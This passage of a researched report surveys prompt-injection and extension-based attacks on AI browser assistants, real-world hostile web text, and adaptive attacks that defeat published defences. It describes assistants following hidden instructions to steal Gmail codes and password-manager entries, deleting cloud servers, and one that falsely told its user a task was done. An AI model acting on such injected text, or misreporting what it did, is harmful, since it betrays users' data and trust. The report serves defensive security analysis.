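Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged them and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have "a full end-to-end prompt injection attack". According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

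OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes a full proof of concept against Atlas. The disagreement may be about the injection, because the researchers used a simplified instruction to show data moving from one site to another, and OpenAI may have wanted proof that a realistic attack would get past its defences. That standard is a reasonable way to decide which reports are urgent, but it makes the model's resistance to injection the only safeguard that counts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that OpenAI itself has acknowledged that models cannot resist every attack.

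Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, and the researchers rated Edge among the safer browsers. Their published results mostly support that rating, since Edge's assistant, Copilot, could not act on pages, although it freely read other sites' tabs.

### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has since closed Atlas, the only browser the researchers attacked successfully. Atlas's release notes, whose last entry is dated 10 March, list no change to how the assistant handled frames. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that other OpenAI products have taken over Atlas's abilities. These products separate the user's accounts to different degrees.

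According to OpenAI, the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser has its own cookies, so it does not automatically share the accounts where the user is signed in through Chrome. The user can still sign in to accounts in this browser, as Stan reported. A separate cloud browser runs on OpenAI's servers. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) reported in August that the cloud browser could now keep the user signed in, and noted that attacks on AI browsers are dangerous because sessions last. The cloud browser was not one of those researchers had attacked that month.

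An extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, works in the user's own signed-in Chrome. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, it asks by default before using each new website, which it identifies by host. Like the same-origin policy, this limits where the assistant can go, but it does not by itself control what information the assistant carries between two approved sites. The user can turn off these prompts, but OpenAI marks that setting as an elevated risk.

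Google has given its assistant more access since the tests began. Auto Browse, which lets Gemini type into pages, arrived while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were still experimenting. In July, Google let its Gemini Spark agent use signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome with the user's permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Auto Browse reached Android phones in the United States in August, with confirmation prompts for some sensitive actions and defences against prompt injection (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). By October it was available in India, where Google warned that web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate AI agents (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

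The results in the table therefore describe the assistants as they were in early 2026. Later versions may be safer because of new defences, or more exposed because they can do more.

### Avoiding AI browsers and the cost of doing so

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended in their paper that users avoid AI browsers for now. On the project's website, last updated on 15 April 2026, they give the milder advice to proceed with caution, and warn particularly against Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts on pages. They also place Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini on the riskier side, and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but better protected. Kohlbrenner later told the university that browser agents "aren't ready for the public".

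Following this advice means giving up useful features. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product in the study and also the least capable. Much of the work that people want to hand over involves several sites. OpenAI suggests using its extension to update a customer's Salesforce record from call notes, and Sood describes Gemini Spark contacting landlords about apartments the user has bookmarked. The employee might want her assistant to compare a supplier's new price with last year's quotation in her mail, then write a reply. She could copy the figures herself, but then the assistant would save her little time. In a post on protecting Atlas, OpenAI said that an agent can help with everyday work because it uses the same browser and data as its user, and that this also makes it a more valuable target.

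Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule under which an assistant that had not read any site could contact any address. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two or more it could contact none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced its output. The rule would block the thefts and forged actions described above, but it would also prevent the employee's assistant from comparing the two prices and sending the reply. Wang and colleagues propose a less restrictive system, SOPGuard, which asks the user before data crosses between sites.

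Even the strict rule would not fully protect users on sites that display messages from strangers next to private data. Trail of Bits sent a hostile message to an Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant collected contact names and parts of other messages. Everything it read came from a single origin, and an assistant that could also write on the page could send the data out through Instagram's own chat.

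## What have security tests of AI browsers shown?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested AI browsers on simple web pages of made-up facts. Other researchers, mostly at security companies, have directed assistants into live services such as Gmail, GitHub and a password manager. The table lists six of their findings and the product makers' last reported responses.

| Finding | Published | Product | What the attack needed | What it reached | Response |
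|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave's Comet finding | August 2025 | Comet | A request to summarise a page with a hostile comment; an open Gmail session | An email address and a one-time sign-in code | Perplexity's fixes were incomplete |
| PerplexedBrowser | March 2026 | Comet with 1Password | A request to handle a hostile calendar invitation; an unlocked 1Password extension | Stored passwords; control of the 1Password account | Both companies added protections, the strongest off by default |
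| BioShocking | June 2026 | Six AI browsers | A request to complete a task on a hostile page; an open GitHub session | Test login details | One maker fixed it |
| Manifold's finding | July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Another extension able to run code on Claude's website | Tasks that read mail, a document and the calendar | No patch by 14 July 2026 |
| BragJack | September 2026 | Five AI browsers | A malicious extension with two common permissions | Control of the assistant in four products, local files in two | Google and Microsoft released fixes |
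| Ghost Field Exfiltration | 2026 | Claude for Chrome | A form with fields the user could not see; approval prompts turned off | Personal details the user had given the assistant | None reported |

### A Reddit comment that led Comet into Gmail

While preparing to let the Leo assistant act on web pages, Brave's engineers looked at how rival products handled the risks. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib explain that one of them, Comet, gave its model part of a web page without separating the page's text from the user's request.

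In one demonstration, a user who was signed in to Gmail opened a Reddit post and asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise it. One comment contained hidden instructions, which Comet followed. Without any further action from the user, it found her email address on her Perplexity account page, requested a one-time sign-in code, read the code in her Gmail, and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account.

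A one-time code is much weaker evidence that the person signing in controls the mailbox if an assistant will open that mailbox on a stranger's instructions. A list of permitted destinations might not have stopped the leak either, because the data left through Reddit, the site the user had asked about.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, so Brave published its account a week later. Further testing showed Perplexity had still not fully prevented this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. Chaikin and Sahib's follow-up post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, described more ways of attacking Comet and other AI browsers, and concluded that the problem affected the whole category.

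### Comet inside an unlocked password manager

In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, a password manager that keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted vault. 1Password's browser extension would help users sign in to websites while Comet worked for them. In *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs describes its attack on this combination. Zenity Labs is the research group of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents.

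The attack began when a user asked Comet to deal with a calendar invitation. Hostile text in the invitation's description directed Comet to 1Password's website, where it opened an entry and displayed the password. Comet then sent the username and password to the researchers' server in a web address and told the user it had dealt with the meeting.

The encryption itself did not fail. To sign in on a new device, a 1Password user needs both a master password and a Secret Key, which her own device generates and 1Password cannot recover. An attacker who learned only the master password would still be locked out. But the owner has to be able to read her own passwords, and the attack took advantage of this:

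1. The user unlocked the extension, which allowed 1Password to decrypt her entries for her.
2. In the setup Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to 1Password's website automatically.
3. When Comet opened the website, 1Password treated the visit as the user's and showed the entries she would have seen.
4. The displayed password became ordinary text in Comet's context, and Comet could send it anywhere.

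Stronger encryption would change nothing here, because the attacker never has to decrypt anything.

In a second demonstration, Comet changed the account's password and sent the researchers the new sign-in details, including the Secret Key. A real attacker could have taken over the whole vault and locked out its owner. Zenity Labs notes that a second authentication factor would have kept the attacker from signing in. It would not have stopped Comet from reading individual entries, as it did in the first demonstration.

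Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, emphasise the limits that still applied. The extension fills in a password only on the site it belongs to, gives access to one item at a time, and does nothing while locked. The first limit protects against a fake bank page, but did not help when Comet read the password on 1Password's own site. The second slows an attacker who is emptying a vault through the extension, but does not help once the attacker controls the account. Locking the extension before Comet started work would have stopped both demonstrations.

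Zenity Labs told both companies on 3 November 2025. 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but in January 2026 it added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in to its website. By 13 February Perplexity had improved its detection of prompt injection, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the assistant from chosen sites. Zenity Labs considers the block the strongest of these measures because it works even when the model has been deceived. But when the researchers published their account, users had to block each site themselves, and 1Password's automatic sign-in was still on by default.

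According to Zenity's more favourable press release, Perplexity had dealt with the underlying problem before publication. The technical post better shows how exposed an ordinary user was, because it describes the default settings.

### Attacks on five browsers

Zenity's researchers had also used a calendar invitation to make Comet read files on the user's computer. Perplexity responded by blocking the assistant's access to local files. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the researchers got around the block twice and reported both methods. Even a rule that does not depend on the model's judgement can fail if it leaves open other ways to reach the same data.

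In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity demonstrated attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini, and Edge with Copilot. In the attack on Claude, a user asked for a summary of her inbox, which contained a hostile email. The attack copied her Gmail, shared her whole Google Drive with the attacker, and took over her Slack, X and Claude accounts. Zenity reports that this worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting.

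Other attacks did damage without stealing data. Zenity planted false entries in the browsing history, and assistants later treated them as facts about the user. On Gemini, this led to the deletion of running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. The false entries stay until the user clears the history, much as poisoned entries stay in an assistant's memory.

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that some of the five makers released patches, while others declined because they considered the behaviour intended. It did not say which makers released patches, so users cannot tell from the report whether their browser is still exposed.

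### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX, the browser security company that found the Tainted Memories flaw, published an attack called BioShocking (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX tested it on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude for Chrome. In each test, a user opened a hostile page and asked the assistant to complete a task there. The page used a fictional setting that made the assistant less likely to refuse. All six copied login details from a GitHub repository that the user was signed in to and gave them to the page.

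Makers train their models to refuse requests to leak credentials. BioShocking got past that training, as a jailbreak does, but the victim was the person using the assistant. It therefore combined jailbreaking with prompt injection, which Willison treats as separate problems.

In LayerX's published test, the assistants took a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. The leak is still serious, because the same access would have let them read real files in the repository. LayerX claims that the method could make an assistant carry out any command, including changing passwords and installing malware, but the test did not show this. LayerX does not report how many times it tried each product.

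LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity and the four other browser makers in October 2025, and to Anthropic in January 2026. By the time of publication, only OpenAI had fixed it. Anthropic's patch had failed, Perplexity had closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma had not replied. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, the only product with a confirmed fix.

LayerX suggests that assistants should ask before copying anything from a signed-in account. The employee in the earlier example would then see a request to copy data from her company's repository while she thought the assistant was doing something else. That should make her suspicious, unless she saw similar requests all day.

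### Malicious extensions

In all the attacks above, the model obeyed text from someone other than its user. A malicious browser extension can attack without relying on that mistake. Many extensions have permission to change the pages a user visits, which ad blockers need to remove ads. AI browsers often let their maker's website send commands to the assistant. An extension that can run code on that website may be able to send commands too, and the assistant will treat them as coming from the maker or the user.

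In April 2026 LayerX found a flaw of this kind in Claude for Chrome and named it ClaudeBleed. The assistant accepted commands from Claude's website without checking which program on the page had sent them. In May Anthropic limited such commands to nine fixed tasks, so an extension could no longer write its own prompts.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Manifold Security found that another extension could still start Claude for Chrome's fixed tasks. The other extension could imitate the signal that was supposed to show that the user had chosen a task. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that Anthropic had limited what outsiders could request without restricting who could make the requests.

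The flaw's severity depends on the user's settings. By default, Claude asks for approval before it starts the task, so the user can stop it. If she has turned on the mode that acts without asking, the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. Its demonstration showed that another program could start a task, but did not show that stolen mail had reached an attacker.

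Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July and found the same weakness, and there was still no patch a week later.

Manifold got the same result whichever Claude model the extension used. Training a model to ignore hostile web pages would not help, because the model receives an approved task that appears to come from its user. The extension itself has to check who sent the command.

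### BragJack

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported in September on BragJack, a set of attacks developed by the security company Forever Security that exploited the same mistake in five products from several makers. Each product had a part inside the browser that could see pages or take actions, and that part accepted commands from a trusted website. An ordinary extension is not supposed to control it, but the researchers' extension used two common permissions to insert its own code into the trusted website, which gave it access to the assistant's powers. The table shows what it could then do.

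| Product | Control the assistant | Read local files | Other access | Reward paid to the researchers | Reported fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini Live | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots | $7,000 | January 2026 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Browsing history, screenshots | $7,000 | None |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | $5,000 | July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 | None |
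| Claude for Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 | None |

The damage depended on how much the maker let the assistant do. According to the researchers, Comet was the worst case because Perplexity had built the whole browser around its agent.

The Chrome and Edge flaws are listed in the public CVE database, with severity scores of 8.8 and 4.2. For the other three products, the only evidence comes from Forever Security. The rewards give its account some support, since companies do not usually pay for reports they consider mistaken. However, the rewards do not show whether the companies have fixed the flaws.

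All five attacks required the victim to have the malicious extension installed already. This is an obstacle for attackers, but the victim need not have chosen an obviously suspicious extension. A trusted extension can turn malicious through an update, or have a security flaw that an attacker can use.

### When an extension can answer the approval prompt

Forever Security reported another case in November (The Hacker News, *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code*, 2026). Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on a computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from a browser signed in to Claude's website, so an extension with access to that website could send Claude Desktop instructions in the user's name.

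Claude asked for permission before acting, but the requests appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, so the extension could approve them itself. In the test, Claude installed a software package that opened the computer's calculator, a harmless way of proving that an attacker could run other code.

An approval prompt protects the user only if the attacker cannot answer it. 1Password's confirmation prompts for credit cards and contact details are safer in this respect because, according to Hall and Sen, a web page cannot hide or cover them.

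The researchers believe an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop if the same person used one Claude account on both. They did not test this, but they had seen personal accounts set up this way on work computers at their customers' companies.

Forever Security told Anthropic about the flaw in May, and Anthropic replied that it had already found it internally. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. The flaw could still be exploited in early November. By then Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users, but according to its help page, some existing users could keep it for now.

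### Forms with fields the user cannot see

An assistant can also leak data without a hostile instruction or forged command. *AI, Fill This Form*, by dos Santos, Terada and colleagues, describes one such attack, which it calls Ghost Field Exfiltration. A page shows the user a short form but contains extra fields she cannot see. The assistant reads the page's code, finds all the fields and fills them in.

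Suppose the employee gives her assistant a document with her contact details and asks it to complete the form on a supplier's page. She sees only a box for her email address, but the assistant also finds fields for her home address and date of birth. It fills those in too and submits the form as she asked, without her knowing that the form requested them.

The researchers built 100 such pages and tested three models in Claude for Chrome on each one, with approval prompts turned off. Each page displayed only an email box and a submit button. All the personal data was invented. The table shows how often the assistant sent everything the hidden fields requested. Each figure for a type of data is based on 20 pages.

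| Type of data requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identification | 95% | 45% | 25% |
| Professional details | 95% | 45% | 30% |
| Location | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Technical secrets, such as API keys | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency data, such as wallet keys | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All pages | 64% | 27% | 19% |

Sonnet and Opus never sent all the requested keys, but they often gave away personal details. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models recognised certain kinds of sensitive data but did not notice that the form was deceptive. People normally enter addresses in forms, so a request for one gives the model little reason for suspicion.

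The way the user supplied the data also mattered. When she pasted it into the chat, Sonnet sent everything in 45% of tests and Opus in 39%. When the assistant had to get the data from a PDF or a web page, both rates were below 12%. The researchers suggest that a model may treat pasted data as approved for use in the form. If so, it would apply the user's permission to the hidden boxes as well as the visible ones.

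Better resistance to prompt injection would not necessarily reduce these rates, because the pages contained no instruction to resist. Dos Santos and colleagues propose that software compare the form's fields with what is visible on the screen before the assistant submits anything, but they did not build or test such a check. They also did not test other companies' products or the mode in which Claude asks before acting, so the results may not apply to either.

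### What a demonstration can establish

A single successful demonstration is enough to show that an attack is possible. The Zenity Labs test showed that a calendar invitation could expose a 1Password user's passwords in the setup the researchers used. Demonstrations also show which protections failed, which is useful to the makers even if the attack works only occasionally.

Most of the demonstrations do not include a success rate. BioShocking worked on all six products tested, but this does not show how often it worked on each one. Researchers can also keep adjusting an attack until it works. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a researcher who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. A video of that success would not show how often the attack failed. Ghost Field Exfiltration is an exception among these findings because the researchers tested a fixed set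 of pages and reported the failures as well.

An attack with a low success rate can still do harm. At a rate of 2%, someone who sent the same hostile invitation to 1,000 people could expect about 20 successes, if all of them asked an assistant to handle it and met the attack's other conditions. Those conditions can reduce the risk more than the model's resistance does. Comet users without 1Password had no vault to lose, and BragJack affected only people who had installed a malicious extension.

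The researchers' employers also have commercial interests. Brave competes with Perplexity. LayerX, which Akamai has acquired, sells protection for AI browsers. Zenity ends its overview of its attacks by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. It also describes the attacks as needing no human intervention, although several began with a request from the user. Such companies have reason to publish their most alarming results and little reason to publish failed attacks. Browser makers have an interest in playing down such results when they call a reported behaviour intended.

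Neither interest makes a finding false, and outside evidence supports several of the findings. Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws that Forever Security reported in their browsers, and The Hacker News checked Manifold's finding in the extension's code. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026), university researchers with no such product to sell, trace the same underlying weakness to assistants that work across the barriers browsers place between websites. The evidence that these attacks are possible is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how often they would succeed. Measuring the success rate requires repeated tests that also count failed attempts.

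## Have criminals and companies used these techniques?

Criminals and companies have both put instructions for AI systems into web pages, links, emails and software. Published reports rarely show whether an assistant followed them, so it helps to separate four kinds of evidence. If a security company finds hidden text on a supplier's website telling assistants to send in their users' customer lists, that is hostile text found in public. It becomes an attempt against a real product when an employee's assistant opens the page, and a successful attack if the assistant sends the list. The fourth kind, a measured loss, requires someone to find out what the leak cost.

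The researchers described in earlier sections successfully attacked real products, but they mostly targeted their own accounts and test data. Almost all the evidence about real attackers is of hostile text and attempted attacks.

### Hostile text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added matching pages from Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches and rejected about half, including tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

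Only the Common Crawl results show how common injections are, because the researchers chose the other pages for containing the phrases. They found injections on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, about eight in every million. The table sorts all 15,387 by apparent aim, and some had more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
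| Restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft were aimed at the developer's hidden instructions, and four at other secrets. Site operators had added 78% of the injections, often to keep AI systems away or spoil their results. Comments and other user posts, which Brave used in its attack on Comet, accounted for 1.4%.

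The researchers also tested 100 of the injections by giving 13 models the pages that contained them, in four formats, and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Plain text was the riskiest format, at 3.9%, probably because it removes the page code that shows which text was hidden. Some of the lower rates are misleading, because long pages often exceeded a model's context and produced an error instead of a summary. The models had no tools, so the test measured how often real injections changed a summary, not how often they would make an agent act.

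Google published a similar study in April 2026. Its researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, had a Gemini model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote businesses or deter AI agents, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. These malicious attempts increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It saw little use of the more advanced methods security researchers had published.

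Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more pessimistic. It concluded in a March 2026 survey that attackers are actively using web injections. The survey describes 12 cases from the company's monitoring and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected text. In four of the cases, attackers tried to make an agent spend money, for example by sending $5,000 to an account they controlled.

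Across Unit 42's whole sample, 28.6% of injections were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. The share meant to get harmful content past AI moderators is 9.5% in the survey's text but 5.5% in its chart. The survey does not give its sample size, so readers cannot convert these percentages into numbers of attacks.

Unit 42 and Google disagree partly because Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if it worked. A single line telling an AI agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical. Google thought a similar command was unlikely to succeed, and most of the people whose injections it found seemed to be experimenting or joking. The low success rates in Khodayari and colleagues' study fit Google's view better, although none of the models they tested could have deleted anything.

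The clearest criminal case in Unit 42's survey is a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, which it reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 injections meant to make an AI ad checker approve it. This was plainly a serious attempt, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker.

Two smaller reports add examples but don't measure how common they are. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* covers ten injections on live sites, whose aims include financial fraud and the theft of API keys. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. All five studies document hostile text found in public. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking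 hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with such traps, but at eight pages in a million they are still rare.

### AI Recommendation Poisoning

In February 2026 Microsoft described a marketing technique it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links in email traffic that led to AI assistants. They found 50 different prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products.

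Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the companies' websites, and some also arrived by email. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prompt already written. It contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The most aggressive prompts were attempts to save whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Companies needed little skill to add the buttons, because free software and website plugins could do it for them. The makers of these tools advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

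If the employee clicked such a button on a supplier's blog, she might get a good summary. Months later, when she asked her assistant to compare suppliers, it might favour that supplier, but only if it had saved the preference and then retrieved and used it.

Microsoft's findings are evidence of attempts against real products, but the company did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the preferences, or whether any recommendation changed. It said only that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer worked. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a poisoned recommendation is invented. Microsoft also describes the prompts both as running automatically and as filling in the assistant's text box, so it is unclear how often users had a chance to read them before they ran.

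The figure of 50 is a poor measure of the technique's reach, because one prompt could sit behind a button on thousands of pages, and a search of email traffic would miss any button whose link nobody had emailed. Microsoft also points out that many of the companies' sites have comment sections, and that an assistant told to trust a site may give more weight to what strangers write there, a danger the companies may not have intended.

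### Alibaba Cloud's questions for AI agents

Another company sent instructions to its own customers' agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer found in early December that ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started to fail after about an hour. Some of the error responses contained instructions for the AI agent that was running the queries. They asked for:

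- the computer's login name and public IP address;
- the email address attached to the developer's code, and the location of the code repository;
- the agent's name and model;
- its task, operating instructions, limits and tools.

The queries needed none of this information. The developer thought someone might have tampered with the tool or the connection, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid, and the instructions appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifier.

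Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that the responses were its own. It explained that a user's agent had made requests at a high rate, which triggered a policy against suspected abuse. The policy blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the agent was running in. The company said this was meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the answers only for security. In future it will take such countermeasures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and will no longer return them as prompts.

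This explanation does not explain why the developer also received the prompt after a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use may have left some mark on his account or computer, but The Hacker News could not determine whether it had. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour at all.

The case is an attempt against a real agent. The developer sent none of the data, there is no sign that anyone else's agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. Its purpose resembles that of the 3,096 web injections meant to expose AI visitors, but its questions went much further. Knowing an agent's task might help the company distinguish abuse from ordinary use, but customers would expect it to ask them, not their software. The valid certificate proved that the response came from Alibaba Cloud, but not that an agent should follow the instructions in it.

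### Scam mail, malware and tools for sale

Criminals have sent emails with text written for AI systems, although the known examples target spam filters more than personal assistants. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice sent on 6 September 2025. The email contained hidden instructions for any language model that read it to classify it as harmless. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* covers cloud storage and health insurance scams that the email security company Sublime Security found. Their hidden text was probably meant to make the filter mistake the emails for creative writing from a newsletter service.

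Both reports describe attempts in real email. Even if the filter let such an email through, the employee would still have to fall for an ordinary scam. Sublime Security says these attacks make up less than 1% of the traffic it sees, but expects the risk to grow as assistants begin to act on the email they read.

Attackers have also tried to obstruct defenders' AI tools. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that a hacking group had put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script. The group presumably hoped that a model asked to analyse the script would refuse because of the subject. This was also an attempt, but it aimed to hide the malware rather than steal data through an assistant.

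A market for indirect prompt injection tools may be emerging. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, found that criminals on closed forums were discussing, developing and selling them. The advertised methods included calendar invitations, which Zenity's researchers had already used against Comet, and malicious advertisements. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported that sellers offered some of the tools by subscription. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, covered the subject in August but relied on Proofpoint, so it isn't independent evidence.

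An advertisement for an attack tool is weaker evidence that a technique is in use than an attempted attack. It shows that sellers expect to find buyers, but criminals exaggerate what their products can do, and a buyer may never get the tool to work.

### Missing victims and harmless pages

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost data or money because an assistant followed a stranger's instructions, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or CoSnitch. This is only weak evidence that assistants are safe, because a successful attack can be very hard to notice. An assistant that opens an employee's mailbox on an attacker's instructions uses her access, so the mail service's records look as if she was reading her mail. She may see nothing unusual either, especially if the assistant also finishes the task she gave it. A poisoned recommendation leaves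 even less evidence, because no private data is sent anywhere.

The lack of known victims is some evidence against widespread theft, but almost none against a few attacks on carefully chosen people. If victims noticed and reported one successful attack in 20, ten independent attacks would produce no reports about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but 100 attacks would do so less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if many attacks use the same unnoticed method, because victims would then tend to miss all of them.

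Counts of hostile pages, by contrast, can overstate the harm, because most of the pages may never hurt anyone. A page does harm only if an assistant reads it, the model follows its instructions, and the assistant has access to something worth stealing or damaging. Counts also grow quickly when one site repeats the same text. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, a single template with instructions to write a story appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

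The same counts can also miss the most dangerous attacks. Khodayari and colleagues could not see pages behind a login or text that a site shows only to AI agents, and a web crawl does not cover private mailboxes. The employee's assistant has its greatest access in her mailbox and on pages where she is logged in, so one email written for her company could do more damage than all 1,463 of those pages.

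## How far do training and detection reduce successful attacks?

Training and detection are the two main ways developers prepare an assistant for attacks that may not resemble any they have seen, such as an email written for one particular company. Training changes the assistant's model so that it ranks instructions by source or ignores commands in outside text. Detection adds a classifier, often a separate and smaller model, that screens what the assistant reads or is about to output. Both make attacks less likely to work, but neither gives the kind of guarantee that software outside the model can enforce.

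The measured reduction in successful attacks depends on the test. Many defences that stop nearly every attack on a fixed list fail against attacks adapted to get past them.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

The main evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which describes attacks on 12 defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that tried an attack, scored the result and revised the text. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Two of the defences dealt only with jailbreaks, and the table covers the other ten.

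| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell which parts to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a separate data channel | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions | 96% |
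| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret phrase | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

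The defences were tested in different ways, so the table is not a ranking. Comparisons are clearest within a single test. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, Meta-SecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Before adaptive attacks were used, the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching were as low as 1% on the same benchmark. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

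These tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their search for ways past the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not have. They defend this as normal practice in security, where a defence that fails after a day's work on rented computers does not count as strong. Their results show that successful attacks exist, but not how often an ordinary criminal would find one. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because detectors are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

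### How SecPO trains a model

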